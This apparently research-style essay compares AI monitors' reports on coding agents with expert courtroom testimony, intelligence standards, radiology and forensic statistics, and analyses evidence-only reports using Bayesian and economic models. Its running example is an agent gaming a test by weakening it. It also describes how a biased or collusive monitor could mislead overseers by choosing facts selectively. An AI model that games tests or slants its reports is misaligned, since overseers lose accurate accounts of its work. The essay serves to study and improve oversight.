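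Verbs in a monitor's report can include conclusions. "The agent changed the test" and "the agent tampered with the test" describe the same edit, but "tampered" also implies that the agent had no right to make it. Similarly, "claimed that all tests pass" suggests a lie, whereas "reported" doesn't. The monitor can replace a loaded verb with a plain one and check what meaning is lost. That meaning is a conclusion, and the monitor should state it separately so that readers can dispute it.

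The choice of details is harder to check. At the trial over the Navy crash, the pilots' families blamed a loss of engine power. The judge admitted the investigator's opinion about the most probable cause but cut a nearby statement that a loss of power remained possible. Everything the jury heard from the report was in it. Similarly, a monitor could make the agent look deceitful by quoting the altered line followed by "all tests pass". If the agent had also told the developer that 40 looked like a typing error, quoting that message would make the same edit look like an honest, if clumsy, repair. Both reports would pass a program that checks whether quotations are accurate.

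For decades, experts in American criminal trials have implied the opinions about a defendant's mental state that Rule 704(b) forbids. *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue* (Buchanan, 2006) describes several ways around the rule. Lawyers have invited jurors to draw an obvious inference, asked experts about imaginary people who closely resembled the defendant, and asked them what was "possible" or "probable".

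Courts have responded inconsistently. One held that an expert shouldn't have said a defendant "was well aware", because the phrase was too close to the legal requirement of knowledge. Another thought that only the word "intended" would have broken the rule in its case. In *United States v. Manley*, the court excluded an answer about a hypothetical person with the defendant's exact clinical history. In *United States v. Salamanca*, the court allowed testimony about a hypothetical person who had the defendant's mental condition and had drunk the same amount of beer, as long as it concerned only the capacity to form the necessary intent.

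Courts have also allowed the wording "consistent with" in some cases and excluded it in others. Buchanan cites a detective who was allowed to testify that the cocaine in a defendant's possession was "consistent with distribution". But *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* (2006), a commentary on Buchanan's article, describes a bribery case in which a corrections expert wanted to say that recordings were "consistent with nonserious conversations between prisoners and guards". The trial judge excluded this testimony, and the appeal court agreed. The commentary concludes that the rule favours form over substance and that courts could manage without it.

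Sometimes, though, a report can imply a conclusion through its facts without being evasive. The commentary recounts a Senate discussion of an imaginary mother who killed her son and said she thought he was Satan. A psychiatrist said an expert should report whether she really mistook her victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that finding wouldn't necessarily mean that she didn't intend to kill her child. A monitor's report could be just as decisive if it quoted the developer's instruction "do not edit the tests" beside the edited test. The overseer would hardly need to be told the verdict and could check every step towards it. Implied conclusions are worrying only when they rest on a step the overseer can't see.

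### What most drug couriers know

In the case of Delilah Diaz, the Supreme Court had to decide how far an expert's testimony may go. Border officers had found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in a car she was driving into the United States from Mexico. She said the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she knew nothing about the drugs. To convict her, prosecutors had to prove that she did know.

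Prosecutors called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had not worked on Diaz's case. The trial judge wouldn't let him say that all couriers know what they are carrying, but did let him say that most do. Flood explained that trafficking organisations are often unwilling to trust an unknowing driver with such valuable cargo, and he admitted under cross-examination that they sometimes use one. The jury convicted Diaz, who later confessed that she had made up the boyfriend.

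The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Diaz v. United States* (2024) that Flood's testimony didn't violate Rule 704(b). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an expert who says all couriers know they are carrying drugs has said that the defendant knew, because "all" includes her, while one who says most couriers know leaves jurors to decide whether she is like most couriers. Justice Jackson agreed and added that the ruling also helps defendants, who could, for example, have a psychiatrist testify that people with severe schizophrenia who commit violence generally don't appreciate that it is wrong.

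Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, noted that nobody thought Flood could have testified that Diaz herself "most likely knew". He couldn't see why the same probability became acceptable when the expert applied it to a group that included her. He also asked what the Court would do with an expert who said that 99% of couriers know. In Bloomberg Tax's *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides* (2024), a law professor said the ruling had "effectively nullified" the rule.

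Gorsuch makes the stronger argument about what jurors learn. Jurors who hear that "most couriers know" also learn that Diaz probably knew, unless they have some reason to think she is unusual. A company that forbids its monitor to write "the agent cheated" should therefore expect it to write that most agents that make this kind of edit are cheating.

A monitor's statement about most agents could still be more useful than a verdict alone, because someone can check it by counting. Flood's "most" came from almost 30 years of experience as an agent. A monitor could instead report how many earlier runs contained the same kind of edit and how many of those runs had been judged to be cheating by human reviewers.

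The count has to come from a source other than the monitor's own verdicts. Gorsuch raised a similar problem with Flood's testimony, arguing that each time such testimony helps convict someone, the next expert can use that conviction as evidence that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. He added that government experts used to testify that all couriers know, until evidence of unknowing couriers forced the government to drop that claim.

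### Two formats in everyday use

American intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards after inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, requires analysts to distinguish clearly between three kinds of statement. Underlying information is what the sources provide. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from the information, their analysis and their assumptions.

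The assumptions category is the most useful part for AI monitors. In the coding case, the information is the altered line and the final message, and the judgment might be that the agent very likely gamed the test. That judgment assumes 40 was the right total and the test was off limits. ICD 203 tells analysts to state such an assumption when an argument depends on it, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. A developer who knows the total should have been 42 could then see which part of the report to reject.

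ICD 203 tells analysts to include every judgment their readers would find useful, even difficult ones that might turn out to be wrong. It also asks for the main message "up front", so readers see the verdict before forming their own view. To keep judgments from becoming vague, it assigns percentage ranges to words of probability, such as 55–80% for "likely". A monitor that used such a scale would have less room for phrases like "might be seen as inconsistent".

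It is hard to tell whether analysts keep observations and conclusions separate, partly because the answer depends on who grades them. Reviewers grade a sample of each agency's reports, scoring each standard on a four-point scale (National Intelligence University, 2024). In the official procedure, two raters agree on their scores and a third checks them (van Gelder, 2019). *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the system relies on the assumption that people can apply the standards consistently.

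One person may not be able to judge reliably whether a report separates facts from judgments. In an experiment in Melbourne, fifteen people with experience of marking essays used most of the official scoring guide on 64 practice reports. Agreement between individual raters was 0.37, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 counts as poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised reliability to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. The raters were not intelligence officers, and the figures combine eight criteria, only one of which was separating information from judgment. But individual agreement was no better than fair on any of the eight. A company that wants to know whether its monitor keeps facts and judgments apart should probably have at least three people rate the monitor's reports.

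Radiologists use a simpler format. Their reports usually have a "findings" section, which describes what the radiologist sees on the scan, and an "impression" section, which says what it probably means. The findings might mention an 8-millimetre nodule in the right lung, and the impression might say that it is probably benign and recommend another scan in some months. A doctor can check the impression against the findings, but one in a hurry can read the impression alone.

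Findings often also list what is absent, such as fluid around the lungs. Many radiologists work through a template organ by organ, which makes it harder to mention only what supports the diagnosis. A monitor could do the same by always reporting which files the agent changed, which tests it ran and whether the log contains a passing run, even when these details are unremarkable.

Radiologists' vocabulary can still make it hard to separate observations from conclusions. A "white patch" on a chest X-ray is close to pure description, and "pneumonia" clearly belongs in the impression. "Consolidation" regularly appears among the findings, but it means that fluid or some other material has replaced the air in part of the lung, which the radiologist infers from the patch. Specialists accept the word because they share the training behind it, but a patient reading the report couldn't check it.

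### Sorting the statements in a report

A workable test is to imagine two readers who distrust the monitor. They have the log, general reference works and any definitions the report uses, but not the monitor's reasoning. If both could determine whether a statement is true, and would agree, it can be listed as an observation. Otherwise it is a conclusion, and the monitor should report what would settle it.

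The quotation and the paraphrase of the altered test count as observations. "Weakened" also counts if the report defines it. "The test passes only because of the edit" is a conclusion until someone runs the original test and adds the result to the record. "To hide the bug" is a conclusion, and so is "cheated", unless the developer has given readers an exact rule to apply.

The result of the test depends on the reader. An experienced programmer can see at a glance that `assertTrue(total)` is a weak check, while a beginner has to work it out or trust the monitor. The monitor should therefore write for the least expert person who will rely on the report.

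Summaries of long logs are also difficult. Two readers might agree that an agent which tried the same repair 200 times did so "repeatedly" but disagree if it tried three times, so a number is safer where the monitor can count. Statements about what did not happen can be harder still. "The agent never told the developer about the edit" sounds like an observation, but readers need the complete log to check it, and they have to decide whether a note in a file the developer was unlikely to open counts as telling.

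## What an overseer can learn from each kind of report

An overseer who learns that a coding agent weakened a test should become more suspicious. If the monitor is honest and the overseer reasons perfectly, probability theory determines exactly how much more suspicious, and whether the monitor's conclusion that the agent cheated should raise suspicion further. Real monitors and overseers fall short of this ideal, but it helps to show where the benefits of separating observations from conclusions could come from.

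### One edit, counted once and counted twice

Suppose a company's coding agents cheat in 5% of runs. They weaken a test in 60% of those runs. They also weaken one in 3% of the other runs, perhaps because the old test was wrong. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own by having people review a sample of logs.

In 10,000 runs, agents would cheat in 500, and 300 of those would contain the edit. They would behave honestly in the other 9,500, and 285 of those would contain it too. An overseer who sees the edit and knows nothing else about the run should therefore put the probability of cheating at 300 in 585, or about 51%.

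Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest when written with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the edit, it is 60% divided by 3%, or 20. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so seeing the edit raises the odds to 20 to 19, which is again a probability of 51%.

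Suppose the monitor writes "the agent cheated" whenever it sees this edit and at no other time. An overseer who already knows about the edit learns nothing more from the verdict, because the monitor would write it whether or not the agent cheated. The verdict's likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of cheating stays at 51%. An overseer who instead counted the edit and the verdict as two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the odds to 400 to 19, or about 95%. If the company accused the agent in all 585 runs, this overseer would expect about 27 false accusations, but there would be 285.

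Ten monitors that all follow the same rule would add nothing either, although ten matching verdicts look like overwhelming evidence.

Double counting does the most damage when cheating is rare:

| Share of runs with cheating | After seeing the edit | After counting the edit twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | over 99% |

The middle column also shows why a verdict can mislead even when the reporter reasons correctly. Developers often test monitors on sets of logs in which about half the agents cheated. A monitor calibrated to that rate would be right to report a 95% chance of cheating for an edited run in the test set, but the same report would be badly overconfident at a company where only 5% of agents cheat. The likelihood ratio is 20 in both places, as long as cheating and honest agents make the edit at the same rates as in the test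 set. This is a good reason to have the monitor report the edit and its likelihood ratio, and let the overseer supply the starting odds.

Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, make the same argument about firearms examiners. Suppose the marks on a bullet are 10,000 times more probable if a particular gun fired it than if another gun did. If police found that gun by searching a database of 100,000 equally likely guns, the odds that it is the right one are only about 1 to 10. With only four possible guns, the same marks would be close to conclusive. An examiner who announces an "identification" has to assume something about the starting odds, usually without knowing the rest of the case. The examiner is also deciding how bad a false identification would be compared with a missed one, which is a decision for the court.

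### Why an ideal reasoner wouldn't mind seeing the verdict

An ideal reasoner who sees the monitor's verdict compares how probable that verdict would be if the agent had cheated with how probable it would be if the agent hadn't, given everything else in the report. If the ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is 1, the verdict adds nothing and the reasoner's belief doesn't change. Otherwise, the verdict can help them make a better decision. A wrong verdict will sometimes mislead even an ideal reasoner, but seeing the verdict can't make their decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it.

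The case for withholding verdicts therefore depends on how real overseers fall short of this ideal, such as by double counting. They may also defer too readily or put in less effort.

An overseer defers too readily when they drop a sound judgment because the monitor disagrees. Suppose the developer has told the overseer that the 40 in the original test was a typing error, and the monitor doesn't know this. If the overseer accepts "the agent cheated" anyway, they ignore the one fact that could have corrected the report. But an overseer who is right less often than the monitor, and can't tell when the monitor is wrong, will do best by following it.

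Lost effort is easier to overlook because the overseer may be behaving sensibly. An overseer might be right 50% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time after spending 20 minutes on the monitor's quotations, while the monitor's own verdicts are right 80% of the time. Those 20 minutes improve the overseer's accuracy by 40 percentage points if the company hides the verdict, but by only 10 if the company shows it. A busy overseer might do the reading for 40 points and skip it for 10, so showing the verdict would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. The overseer may consider the 20 minutes saved worth the lost accuracy, even though the company wanted the 90%.

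Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012) built a formal model of this problem in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*. They assume that jurors find evidence tiring to process. A judge can then make verdicts more accurate by excluding evidence of some value, because jurors will concentrate on more valuable evidence. With monitors, hiding the verdict could easily reduce accuracy instead. If the quotations are so hard to follow that the overseer won't read them whether or not the monitor's verdict is shown, hiding it reduces accuracy from 80% to 50%.

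### When the verdict is worth more than the listed observations

So far the monitor's verdict has followed mechanically from one edit. A good monitor might detect much more than it lists, as a witness can recognise that a man is drunk without being able to explain how he can tell. For example, the agent may have worked on the test suspiciously soon after a run of failures, or given an oddly vague explanation. The verdict might then be the only way this information reaches the overseer.

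Suppose that, among runs containing the edit, the monitor says "cheated" in 80% of those where the agent did cheat and 20% of those where it didn't. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, in addition to the edit's 20, and raises the probability of cheating from 51% to 81%. If the monitor doesn't say "cheated", the probability falls to 21%. An overseer who knew only about the edit and treated all 585 runs as cheating would make 285 mistakes, while one who followed the monitor's verdicts would make 117. An evidence-only report would lose this improvement unless the monitor could describe what else it had noticed.

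The overseer can give the verdict this much weight only if somebody has measured the 80% and the 20% on runs similar to the one under review. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations that show how much such figures can change with task difficulty. They had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defend its answers to multiple-choice questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged it and decided whether to accept them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model accepted 67% of the initially correct answers without revision and 15% of the incorrect ones, so acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. That difference could be due to chance, but acceptance showed no sign of being evidence for a correct answer. Good results on the easier questions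 would therefore have given an overseer no reason to trust the verdicts on the harder ones.

### Weighing the examiner or the marks

Forensic scientists disagree about a similar choice. When an examiner says that two bullets came from the same gun, a court could treat that statement as the evidence and ask how often such statements are right, or treat the marks on the bullets as the evidence and ask how rare they are.

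Aggadi and colleagues evaluate the statement using an earlier study in which 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases whose origins the researchers knew. Examiners said "identification" for 77% of the bullet pairs that came from the same gun and 0.79% of the pairs that came from different guns. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 97 for bullets, and the ratio for cartridge cases is 92. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than the word implies. In earlier research that they cite, both examiners and members of the public took "identification" to mean a likelihood ratio above 100,000.

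This approach works even when examiners can't explain their skill, so it suits monitors whose judgment is good but hard to put into words. Developers also don't have to decide whether an answer such as "unclear" counts as an error, because it has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the monitor gives that answer for cheating runs and for honest ones.

Biedermann (2024) objects in *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* that this approach ignores the features of the case at hand, a fault he calls "feature agnosticism". One examiner may say "identification" after finding very distinctive marks, and another may say it after finding common ones. A court that considers only the examiners' general record will give both statements the same weight.

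Aggadi and colleagues also estimated a separate likelihood ratio for each pair of bullets, based on how strongly the examiners agreed about it. For one pair, 30 of 52 examiners said "identification", and the estimated ratio was about 5. For another, all 26 examiners did, and the ratio was more than 100,000. The overall figure of 97 would be far too high for the first pair and far too low for the second.

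Biedermann prefers a likelihood ratio, proposed by William Thompson and colleagues in 2003, that accounts for both the rarity of the features and the chance that the examiner wrongly reports a match. Suppose one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, and the laboratory would wrongly report a match in one case in a thousand. A reported match then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000. Even if the profile were one in a billion, the ratio would hardly change, because almost all false matches would come from laboratory errors.

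The same reasoning shows what an overseer gains from a verified quote, a passage that software has confirmed to appear word for word in the log. Suppose the monitor never misses the edit but wrongly reports it in 2% of the runs that don't contain it. Its unsupported statement that the agent made the edit has a likelihood ratio of about 12, which raises the probability of cheating to 39%. If the monitor quotes the old and new lines and software finds the change in the log, the overseer can rule out a false report and use the full ratio of 20, which raises the probability to 51%. Even an ideal reasoner would gain from this, whereas the arguments about deference and lost effort depend on weaknesses in the overseer.

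But checking the quotation more thoroughly could never raise the ratio above 20, since honest agents sometimes make the edit too. Biedermann describes a similar limit with a bloodstain at a crime scene. If the criminal certainly left the blood and one person in a million shares its DNA profile, a match with the suspect has a likelihood ratio of a million for the claim that the suspect is the criminal. With equally good DNA evidence, his formula gives a ratio of only about 10 if there is an even chance that the criminal left the blood, and otherwise a 10% chance that the suspect left it there innocently.

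Biedermann accepts that courts will often have to rely on the examiner's statement, because the features in many fields are hard to measure. An overseer can rely less on a monitor's statement when it flags a recognisable edit, because developers can search for such edits and count them in thousands of logs. When a monitor reports that an agent's explanation seemed evasive, the overseer may have only the monitor's past accuracy to judge the report by.

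### A reporter who wants to win

These calculations assume that the reporter isn't trying to influence the result. A debater is, because the procedure assigns it a side. A monitor might be too, if its developers have rewarded it for finding misconduct or if it is protecting another AI system. Economists have studied such reporters for decades and have reached conclusions that depend largely on whether the reader can check what the reporter says.

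Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed statements that nobody can check. A sender knows a number, such as how much damage an agent has done, and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the two want somewhat different actions, the sender will never reveal the exact number. At best, the sender reveals which of several ranges the number falls in, and the ranges can be narrower when they want more similar things.

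Wolitzky (2024) gives a version simple enough to calculate in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course. Suppose damage runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the monitor wants the overseer to treat it as worse than it is by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, the monitor can credibly use up to seven grades of severity. If it is 0.1, the monitor can use only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If it is 0.25 or more, the overseer can learn nothing from the monitor's rating. A finer scale would fail because the monitor would have an incentive to report the next grade up, and the overseer would know it.

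Wolitzky notes that a sender's words carry no information if the sender always wants the same one of two actions. Debaters are in this position, because one assigned to argue that the agent cheated will say so whether or not it did. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. A judge loses nothing by ignoring a debater's bare verdict, though an honest monitor's bare verdict can be valuable.

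A reader can learn much more from statements they can check. Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, in *Good News and Bad News*. He showed that a suspicious buyer can force the salesman to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman had reached essentially the same result.

Suppose a monitor wants an agent to look good. The agent took ten tests, and the monitor can show or withhold the results but can't alter them. If the agent passed all ten, the monitor will show the results, so an overseer who sees no results can infer that the agent passed at most nine. A monitor whose agent passed nine will then want to show that, so that the overseer doesn't group its agent with worse ones. Now silence means eight at most, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. The overseer therefore treats silence as a score of zero, and the monitor has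 no reason to withhold the results unless the agent passed no tests.

The argument requires the overseer to be suspicious enough to draw these inferences and able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that, in effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Overseers of AI can seldom verify this. If a monitor doesn't mention a message to the developer about the edit, there may have been none, or the monitor may have overlooked or hidden it. A fixed list of items, like a radiologist's template, partly solves the problem. If every report must include the result of the original test, a missing result is obvious and the overseer can treat it as bad news.

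### Three true facts out of twenty

A reader can rarely take in everything, so Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. A reader may therefore learn very little from a short report, even if every fact in it is true.

Suppose a log contains 20 independent facts, each equally likely to look like evidence for or against the agent having cheated. A reporter who wants to show cheating needs three facts that seem to support its claim. It fails only if the log contains fewer than three, which happens in 211 of the 1,048,576 equally likely combinations. The reporter can therefore find three such facts 99.98% of the time, and a reporter who wants to show that the agent didn't cheat can do so equally often.

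None of the facts in this example distinguishes cheating from honesty, but the reporter's selection can make even informative facts nearly useless to the overseer. Suppose each fact points to cheating 60% of the time when the agent cheated and 40% of the time when it didn't. Each fact that points to cheating then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the overseer picked three facts at random and all three pointed to cheating, the combined ratio would be about 3.4, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 15%. But if the reporter picked three because they pointed to cheating, the overseer learns only that at least three such facts existed. This is true of more than 99.6% of honest runs and nearly all cheating runs, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.004 and the probability stays at about 5%.

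The overseer could verify every word of all three quotations and still learn almost nothing. This is a serious problem for evidence-only reports because no rule about wording addresses it. A longer list helps if the overseer also knows how many facts the reporter had to choose from. If the reporter can show that 15 of 20 facts point to cheating, the likelihood ratio is about 78, because honest runs rarely contain that many such facts. Real facts in a log vary in strength and aren't independent, and a single decisive one, such as a message in which the agent describes its plan to deceive the developer, could outweigh the other 19, so the overseer still needs to know what the reporter left out.

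### Rival reporters

An obvious remedy is to let someone with the opposite interest choose facts too. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties to get all the relevant information, because suspicion alone can force them to disclose it. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for some of what the decision-maker lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

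The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise Milgrom and Roberts' condition for full disclosure as requiring that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between two opposing answers meets this condition if one of the answers is correct, because one debater then benefits from showing what happened in the log. Two monitors that both try to protect the agent don't meet it, however many facts they report.

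Kovařík and Carey (2019) applied similar ideas to AI debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, called feature debate, the debaters take turns revealing individual facts about the world and can't offer any reasoning. The judge reasons ideally but has limited patience and can check only one fact per debate. One check is enough to deter lying, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and punish it.

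Kovařík and Carey proved that the true answer wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact alone. One debater may have to reveal them all because the other can spend its turns on facts that are true but irrelevant. In a shorter debate, the error can be large. For example, if two debaters disagree about whether the sum of 100 whole numbers is odd or even, a judge who has seen 99 of the numbers may still have no idea who is right, since the last number could change the answer.

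Adding an opposing debater also does little to fix the problem of the 20 facts if each debater shows only three. When each fact is equally likely to point either way, both sides can find three facts that support them 99.96% of the time, so the judge almost always sees three facts for each side. An opponent helps more when it can reveal something decisive or explain why the other side's facts are misleading, for example by quoting the message in which the agent told the developer that 40 was a typing error. But this may take an argument as well as a quotation, and the strictest version of the proposal would forbid the argument.

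Adding reporters can even leave the overseer worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied senders who must give something up to disclose checkable information. When one sender discloses more, the others have less reason to disclose, and under some conditions the receiver is worse off with more senders. AI systems are in this position if finding and presenting evidence uses up limited computing time or space in the report.

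### How many checks are enough

Overseers who choose what to check don't have to rely on what the reporter chose to include. Zhang and colleagues work out how much confidence this can give overseers, using a model based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. In their version, the verifier is a person with limited time, and the prover is a language model that supplies the details the person asks for.

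Each check can go wrong in two ways. A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out perfectly, because the check looked in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues call the highest probability of this *q*. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, for instance by misreading a line. They write *c* for the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. Assuming the worst, that every bungled check lets the claim pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

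1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose that when a claim is false, each of the 20 facts still has an even chance of seeming to support it. If the overseer asks the reporter for three supporting facts, *q* is 99.98%, and careful reading barely helps. If the overseer instead picks three facts at random and requires all three to support the claim, *q* is 12.5%. If the overseer carries out this check correctly 90% of the time, the false claim passes at most 21% of the time. However, a true claim will sometimes fail the random check because one of the chosen facts doesn't seem to support it.

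Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that an AI system reports as having no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and checks one at random. If there are 100 requirements and only one is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks must pass to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5%, but the organiser might have time for only twenty. The organiser can also follow up suspicious answers, but this guarantee covers only the random checks.

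Smaller checks can still be better than one thorough check, because people carry them out more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check that an AI system has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly. The person can redo the whole multiplication, which would catch any error if done perfectly. But Zhang and colleagues assume people get it right only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong answer could pass in up to 6.2% of cases. Alternatively, the person can do five quick randomised checks, each of which a wrong answer passes at most half the time. A wrong answer passes all five at most 3.3% of the time, and a right answer passes all five at least 91% of the time.

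That result depends on assumed figures for human reliability, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any people. If redoing the multiplication were a little easier, the single thorough check would meet their targets too. Each extra check gives the person another chance to make a mistake and reject a true claim, so an overseer who opens 50 quotations won't necessarily make better decisions than one who opens five.

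### Predictions for experiments

If overseers defer too readily to a monitor, showing them its verdict alongside its evidence should lower their accuracy when the monitor is wrong and raise it when the monitor is right. Researchers need to report the two effects separately, because they could cancel out in an average. The verdict should be most useful when it reflects things the monitor detected but can't list, and least useful when it only restates the quoted evidence.

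Researchers could also find out why a verdict causes harm, since each cause should affect overseers' behavior differently. Overseers who double count the evidence should be too confident even when they reach the right answer, and should become less confident once they learn that the verdict rests entirely on the edit they have already seen. Overseers who put in less effort should open fewer quotations and finish sooner. Overseers who defer to the verdict should read just as much, decide correctly and then change their minds when the verdict appears.

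Removing the verdict shouldn't help much against a reporter that selects its facts dishonestly. Requiring the reporter to cover a fixed list of items, telling overseers how many facts it could choose from, or letting overseers pick passages at random should help more. In debates, verified quotes should be most useful when a few passages settle the question, and less useful when the answer depends on more passages than the debaters have room to show.

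Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people would check claims in one of three ways. One group would review a whole claim at once, another would do a set of smaller checks with the evidence supplied in advance, and a third would do the same smaller checks with the evidence supplied on request. Every group would have the same total time, including the time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. Their model predicts that smaller checks will help only if they are easier by enough to offset the extra chances of a mistake. To test this, researchers would have to count the true claims that people reject as well as the false ones they accept.

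## How jurors respond when experts hold back their conclusions

The 1984 ban on expert opinions about a defendant's sanity matters most if those opinions sway jurors. Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, tested this with mock jurors, people who consider an invented or simplified case and give a verdict. Each participant received one of ten versions of an insanity case. One had no expert testimony. In the other nine, experts testified for the defence, the prosecution or both, and stopped at one of three levels. At the lowest level, they gave only a diagnosis. At the next, they addressed the "penultimate issue", meaning the questions just short of the verdict, such as whether the defendant could tell right from wrong. At the highest, they said whether the defendant was sane.

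The level of testimony did not affect the pattern of verdicts. The study divided its participants among ten versions, so it could easily have missed a small effect, but Fulero and Finkel also found a likely reason for the result. Jurors seemed to infer conclusions that no expert had stated, or to remember hearing them.

An overseer who reads the altered test line and infers that the agent cheated has done what the proposal asks. But if they wrongly remember the monitor calling it cheating, they are attributing their own guess to the monitor and may be surer of it than they should be. A company could check for this mistake by asking overseers who have read an evidence-only report what the monitor concluded, and seeing whether they correctly answer that it gave no conclusion.

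### Is a ban on verdicts only cosmetic?

Two years before that experiment, Rogers and Ewing (1989), in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions*, had called the ban "a cosmetic fix". Its supporters hoped it would solve several problems: the damage that famous trials did to the profession's reputation, opinions based on too little clinical data, experts' excessive influence on juries, and experts' lack of expertise in moral and legal questions. Rogers and Ewing replied that these worries went back to the McNaughtan case of 1843, and that the arguments for the ban were based more on emotion and speculation than on research. They also thought the ban would distract people from deeper faults in how experts evaluate defendants. They wanted courts to consider standard procedures for those evaluations, stricter requirements for experts, more control over the courtroom process, and less adversarial hearings.

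Their argument applies to monitors with little change. A monitor that read only the last page of a log is unreliable whether or not it writes "cheated". If a company deletes that word from the report and keeps the quotations, the report will look more neutral but will still be based on only the last page.

The best reply to Rogers and Ewing comes from *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, a paper about pathologists and anthropologists who testify about violent injuries, though it wasn't written as a reply to them. Like Aggadi and colleagues, it argues that experts should give only a likelihood ratio because the starting odds lie outside their expertise. On this view, experts don't know enough to give a verdict, so they should withhold it even if it wouldn't influence any juror.

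This is a good reason not to ask for a verdict from a monitor that sees one log and knows nothing else about the company. The reason is weaker when the monitor has read the developer's instructions and knows how often agents cheat, since its starting odds may then be as good as the overseer's. It also doesn't support the strictest version of the proposal, because an expert who gives a likelihood ratio is still interpreting the evidence.

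Experts who hold back too much can do harm. *Current state* (Kennedy and Champod, 2026), a review of how DNA scientists assess and report their results, recounts the case of Farah Jama, an Australian convicted of rape. A DNA profile from an intimate swab matched his, and no other evidence incriminated him. Investigators later found that contamination in the hospital examination room explained the match. The jury had misinterpreted an accurate observation, and jurors needed an expert to explain how DNA can end up somewhere its owner has never been.

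An expert's silence can also lead people to give evidence too little weight. Kennedy and Champod describe an American DNA analyst who refused to answer a question that matched the alleged circumstances of the case. The refusal damaged the analyst's credibility, and the DNA results counted for little. A monitor that declines to explain an edit could lose an overseer's trust in the same way, even if every quotation is correct.

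### Firearms testimony in softer words

Judges who let firearms examiners describe marks but limit what they conclude are guessing how jurors will respond. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) tested this guess in two experiments, reported in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*. Participants read about a masked man who fired a gun into the floor during a failed robbery of a convenience store. Two days later, police found a 9-millimetre handgun in the defendant's possession during a routine traffic stop. An examiner with 12 years at the state crime laboratory had compared test shots from that gun with the bullet from the store. Participants saw no other testimony.

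In the first experiment, 1,420 people each read one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) lists the human results alongside a later repetition of the experiment with an AI system. When the examiner said the comparison was inconclusive, 21% of participants voted guilty. When the examiner "identified" the bullet as coming from the defendant's gun, 61% did. Four other ways of describing a match produced rates between 55% and 62%, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Of the softer phrases, only saying that the gun "cannot be excluded" made a clear difference, with 39% voting guilty.

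One of the ineffective phrases was that the bullet "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun. Literally, this means only a probability above 50%, far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 60% of participants convicted. They may not have taken the phrase literally, because the examiner first said he had identified the bullet and then explained what this meant. Two of the other alternatives had the same structure. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of qualifying a conclusion than about the effect of removing it.

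The remaining version was closer to an observation. The examiner said that the bullet had markings "consistent with being fired by the defendant's gun" and that the class characteristics (features that many guns share, such as calibre) were in complete agreement. Of the participants who read this version, 55% voted guilty.

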